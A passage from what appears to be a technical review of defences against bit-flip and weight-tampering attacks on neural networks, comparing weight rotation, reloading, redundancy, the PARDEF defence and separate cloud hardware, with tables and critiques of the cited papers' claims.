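Liu and Chen also ran the random test on three other models, but the unprotected versions failed in only one or two of 1,000 trials, so the lack of failures with rotation is strong evidence only for Qwen2.5-7B. The timings for FaR and *RADAR* come from Liu and Chen's GPU versions, which may be slower than carefully optimised ones.

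Progressive bit search pushed the perplexity of eight unprotected models above 100 after 2 to 18 bit flips. With rotated weights, six of the models stayed below that level for all 100 flips, while OPT-125M exceeded it after 79 and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99. QuaRot protected the five largest models equally well, so most of the protection seems to come from rotation in general.

An attacker needs the 1,906 flips in the table to reproduce one particular failure in OPT-125M, but fewer flips can do milder damage. The search needed only 79 to push the model's perplexity above 100. An adaptive attacker might do even better by searching for new weaknesses in the rotated model. Rotation also leaves some numbers unprotected, including the scale factors of quantised weights, where one flipped bit can change a whole group of weights.

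### Reloading and redundancy

Once the system detects a bit flip, it can reload clean weights, but this interrupts service. At 5 gigabytes a second, reloading a 100-gigabyte model takes 20 seconds, which may be acceptable for a chatbot but not for a moving car. To avoid this delay, Li and colleagues set suspicious weights to zero, so the model can continue immediately with slightly lower accuracy. *BARE-AI* resets weights that look abnormal for their layer, which restored vision models to nearly normal accuracy but only partly repaired language models.

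Redundancy means running the same calculation more than once. Two runs can reveal an error but not which answer is right, while three allow a majority vote. *ReaLM* (2025) rates redundant circuits high for detecting and correcting errors but low for hardware efficiency, since even two runs double the computation. These ratings are for the general technique and do not come from tests on complete models. Runs that read the same corrupted weight give the same wrong answer, so protection against Rowhammer requires separate copies of the weights, preferably on separate machines.

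### One defence against several kinds of attack

An attacker who can edit a model's file can do more than flip a few bits. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) tested a defence called PARDEF against bit flips, changes to whole channels, and tiny changes to many weights. PARDEF shuffles and rescales the network's channels using a secret key, adds an error-correcting code to the stored weights, and runs each input several times with random noise added to the weights. If the result is uncertain, it runs the input 25 times and takes a vote.

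The table shows the percentage of initially correctly classified images that the model misclassified after each attack. Each range covers six combinations of model and data set. One adaptive attacker targeted a single part of PARDEF, and the other combined knowledge of several parts.

| Attack | No defence | PARDEF, one part targeted | PARDEF, several parts targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | 71–85% | 34–41% | 42–50% |
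| Whole channels | 80–93% | 40–61% | 49–70% |
| Tiny changes to many weights | 20–59% | 5–19% | 10–24% |

Duan and colleagues say that PARDEF reduces the success rates of adaptive attacks by about 40% to 70%, but in their own results the reductions range from 25% to 80% for the attacker who targets one part. In the worst case against the stronger attacker, PARDEF reduced the success rate only from 25.7% to 24.4%.

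The comparisons with other defences also have problems. Duan and colleagues found that *Aegis* reduced one model's accuracy by 17.2 percentage points, compared with 1.26 points in the original paper. They report this difference, but it makes PARDEF's loss of 1.6 to 5.3 points look better. *Aegis* still resisted the standard bit-flip attack better than PARDEF did. The tests omit BitShield, a defence for compiled models, because its code was not public. The references for two other defences and two of the attacks do not lead to the papers that describe them, which makes it hard to check exactly what the researchers ran.

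The claimed 70% reduction in model size comes from comparing 8-bit weights with an original four times as large. An ordinary 8-bit version of the paper's smallest model would take up about 0.49 megabytes, while the protected version takes up 0.57, so the protection adds about 18%.

PARDEF is also supposed to refuse to load a model with damage that its code cannot repair. The code could not repair about a third of the damaged blocks. At that rate, a model with ten damaged blocks would load only about 2% of the time, so the reported success rates seem to come from models that ran despite damage that should have stopped them from loading.

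PARDEF mainly protects files before loading. When 75 bits flipped after loading, as they would in a Rowhammer attack, 68% to 75% of images were affected, compared with 44% to 49% when the same number flipped in the file. A signed hash is a simpler defence against file tampering and would detect any change, but it couldn't repair the damage.

### Keeping users on separate hardware

In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker shares a GPU with the victim. A cloud provider can prevent this sharing by giving each customer a separate machine. This defence works regardless of the number format, the model or how much the attacker knows about the model's defences.

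Separate hardware also avoids a weakness of defences in the model. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot take control of the operating system, but the *GPUBreach* attack did. An attacker with that control could switch off a software check or replace the hash it compares against.

Separation does not protect against attackers who don't need to share the machine. The table is based on how each defence works, not on a test that compared them.

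| Attacker or fault | Separate hardware | Signed file, checked at loading | Keyed check on every read | Rotated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer using Rowhammer | Stops it | No protection | Detects most damaging flips | More flips needed |
| Malicious program on the owner's machine | No protection | No protection | Detects most damaging flips, unless the program takes over the machine | More flips needed, unless the program takes over the machine |
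| Someone who alters the file before loading | No protection | Stops it | Works only if the signatures come from a clean copy | Little protection |
| Someone glitching the chip | No protection | No protection | Detects some changed weights, but not skipped instructions | Limits damage from some changed weights |
| Supplier who signs a bad model | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
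| Accidental bit flip in memory | No protection | No protection | Detects it if it hits a top bit | Limits the damage |

A dedicated machine is the most reliable way for a company renting cloud GPUs to protect itself from other customers, but the company pays for the whole machine even when it is partly idle. A car or drone normally has no other customers on its computer, so its maker gains little from separating customers and has to rely on ECC, checks on the weights and control over which programs can run.
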